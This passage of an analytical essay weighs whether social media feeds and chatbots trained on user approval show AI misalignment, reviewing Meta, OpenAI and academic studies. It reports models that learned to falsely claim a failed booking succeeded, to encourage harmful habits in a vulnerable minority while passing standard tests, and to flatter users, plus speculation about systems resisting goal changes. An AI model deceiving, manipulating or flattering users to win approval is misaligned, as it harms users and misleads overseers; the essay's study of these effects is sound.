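So more data and better predictions won't help, since they only make the system better at the wrong task. This explains well why a proxy can fail, even in simple software that works as designed. One of Lerman's examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site sorted songs by earlier downloads, with no machine learning, a few songs got most of the attention, and which ones did varied a lot between identical copies of the site. Quality was a poor guide to popularity.

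Lerman is less convincing on harm. The abstract treats rising mental health problems and polarisation as consequences of functional misalignment, but the paper later says that researchers still debate whether social media affects mental health at all. Explaining how misalignment could cause these harms doesn't show that it did. The experiments that switched ranking off found little change in hostility between political parties, which is some evidence against the theory that amplification is the root cause of polarisation.

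### A feed doesn't plan

Shah's deeper objection was that the AI in alignment arguments acts deliberately and plans in unfamiliar situations, while recommenders don't. One of the post's authors replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, and that these could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought most reinforcement learning systems were better described as repeating whatever had worked in the past, with a few exceptions like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

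A recommender system can illustrate misalignment without planning ahead. X's formula adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time, and it can still promote a post that the user would rather not have seen. Proving mass harm doesn't require showing that the system plans either, since things that can't plan, such as lead paint, can also harm many people.

Whether a system plans matters a great deal for a forecast, because a system that plans might foresee that its makers will change its goal and try to stop them. Recommenders offer no precedent for that. X's engineers changed the weight on "not interested" four times in a few months, and the software did not resist. When Facebook hesitated to change its ranking, it was because the company wanted to keep people on the app.

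### People noticed the harm

AI safety researchers worry most about failures that nobody detects in time, for instance because a system behaves well whenever it is tested. Social media looks like the opposite case. Parents, journalists and employees have complained about it for years, researchers have run trials with tens of thousands of people, and governments have passed laws. Someone could reasonably find this reassuring, since it suggests society can spot a harmful system and argue about it while there is still time to act.

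However, people suspected harm long before anyone could measure it. Facebook launched in 2004, and researchers still disagree about how its ranking affects mental health. Even where the company agreed that something was wrong, as with reshares, about two years passed between the ranking change and the cut in the weight given to them. Facebook had the data, the staff and complete control of the software, and the software wasn't hiding anything. A system that did hide something would presumably take longer to catch, and one that had become essential to the business would be harder to switch off.

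Slow detection is a failure only if there was a harm to detect. A writer who accepts that the evidence on teenage depression is unsettled can't also cite the lack of action on it as proof that society reacts too slowly. Facebook's reshare weight is a better example, because the company itself decided it was a mistake.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

Chatbots provide evidence that doesn't rely on an analogy with feeds. Some companies train chatbots on the same kinds of signal as feeds, and researchers can observe both the signal and the resulting behaviour.

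The clearest case is an experiment at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the company's chatbot can add a heart emoji to its replies. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts for each version.

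| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness and safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | 28% more | Helpfulness lower still, safety about the same as at 0.1 |

The chatbot became more bubbly. When the weight on hearts was too high, it also began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so a warm goodbye predicts a heart even when nobody wanted the conversation to end. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so 28 percent more hearts means roughly three extra per 10,000 messages.

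This experiment is a better illustration of a proxy going wrong than any feed, because the objective is known, the comparison is randomized and the side effect is easy to see. But the researchers counted hearts rather than measuring whether users were better off, so the experiment can't serve as proof of harm.

Meta has also trained chatbots for engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta trained the model mainly on trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging, and chose some training examples by predicting whether the user would write back within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, by as much as 19.4 percent on a measure of depth. WhatsApp, Wiblin's example of an app without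 a recommender, now has software tuned for engagement. For a forecast about companies, this chatbot training is stronger evidence than the history of feeds, because it shows one of the same companies giving the same kind of target to a newer kind of AI.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval teaches a model to manipulate people, which neither study above was designed to test. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by language models.

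In one set of conversations, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. They gave bad ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

In another set, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them would reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible answers. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. People could miss such a failure, since an average over all users would look fine.

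These behaviours appeared in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so they didn't depend on long-range planning. But the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results show what training does when such users exist. They don't establish how many real people are like that. The researchers argue that using real people would have been costly and might have been unethical.

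### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case came five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

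According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to release the update based on the users' reactions.

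*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds that users of the new version were more likely to come back each day. It reports that OpenAI went back to a late-March version, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic. In August the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less flattering GPT-5. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

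OpenAI dealt with the most obvious flattery within days, after users mocked it in public, but left a milder form in place for months. This episode supports the argument about slow detection and commercial pressure better than most of social media's history does. It is weaker as an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation of the causes an early assessment.

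Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't prove mass harm, because some of those people would have become ill anyway and neither figure comes with a comparison group. Individual conversations can still be damning, such as one in which the chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling his family what he intended.

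*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tests the effect of flattery on people more directly. Across 11 models, it found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering chatbots made participants less inclined to act considerately towards others. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on those ratings would make it flatter users more. This is good evidence of divergence, though how people say they will behave after one conversation may not predict what they do later.

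### Two weeks without AI assistants

It is hard to separate cause from correlation in research on chatbots and well-being, as it is in research on social media. In a joint study with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab researchers found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but they warned that this was only a correlation. People who are already lonely may talk to chatbots more.

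A trial that ran from May to July 2026 avoids this problem by having people stop using AI assistants. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day, with a browser extension blocking the main services. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

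| Outcome | Effect of the longer break |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 SD |
| Emotional state | No significant effect |
| Wider psychological well-being | No significant effect |
| Daily time spent working | No significant effect |

The 95 percent interval for loneliness runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the benefit could be tiny. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered again. The trial did not detect an effect on emotional state, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The interval at the follow-up ran from 0.07 SD worse to 0.22 SD better, and the 0.06 SD benefit of quitting Facebook is well within that range.

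Dropout is a bigger worry than in the Facebook trial. After two weeks, 86 percent of the two-week group were still answering surveys, compared with 74 percent of the one-day control group. The trial would exaggerate the benefit if the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, and understate it if they were lonelier. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn about $74 more for complying.

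If the effect is real, it may have nothing to do with misalignment. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3 percent of conversation topics were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has one less reason to call their mother, and this would be true even if the assistant were perfectly aligned.

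The trial therefore can't show what training a chatbot for approval does to people, just as experiments in which people quit Facebook can't show what its ranking does. To find that out, researchers would have to keep people on a chatbot, randomly assign them to versions trained with different weights on approval, and measure their well-being for months. Meta's live test randomly assigned users to versions with different weights, but it measured heart reactions rather than well-being.
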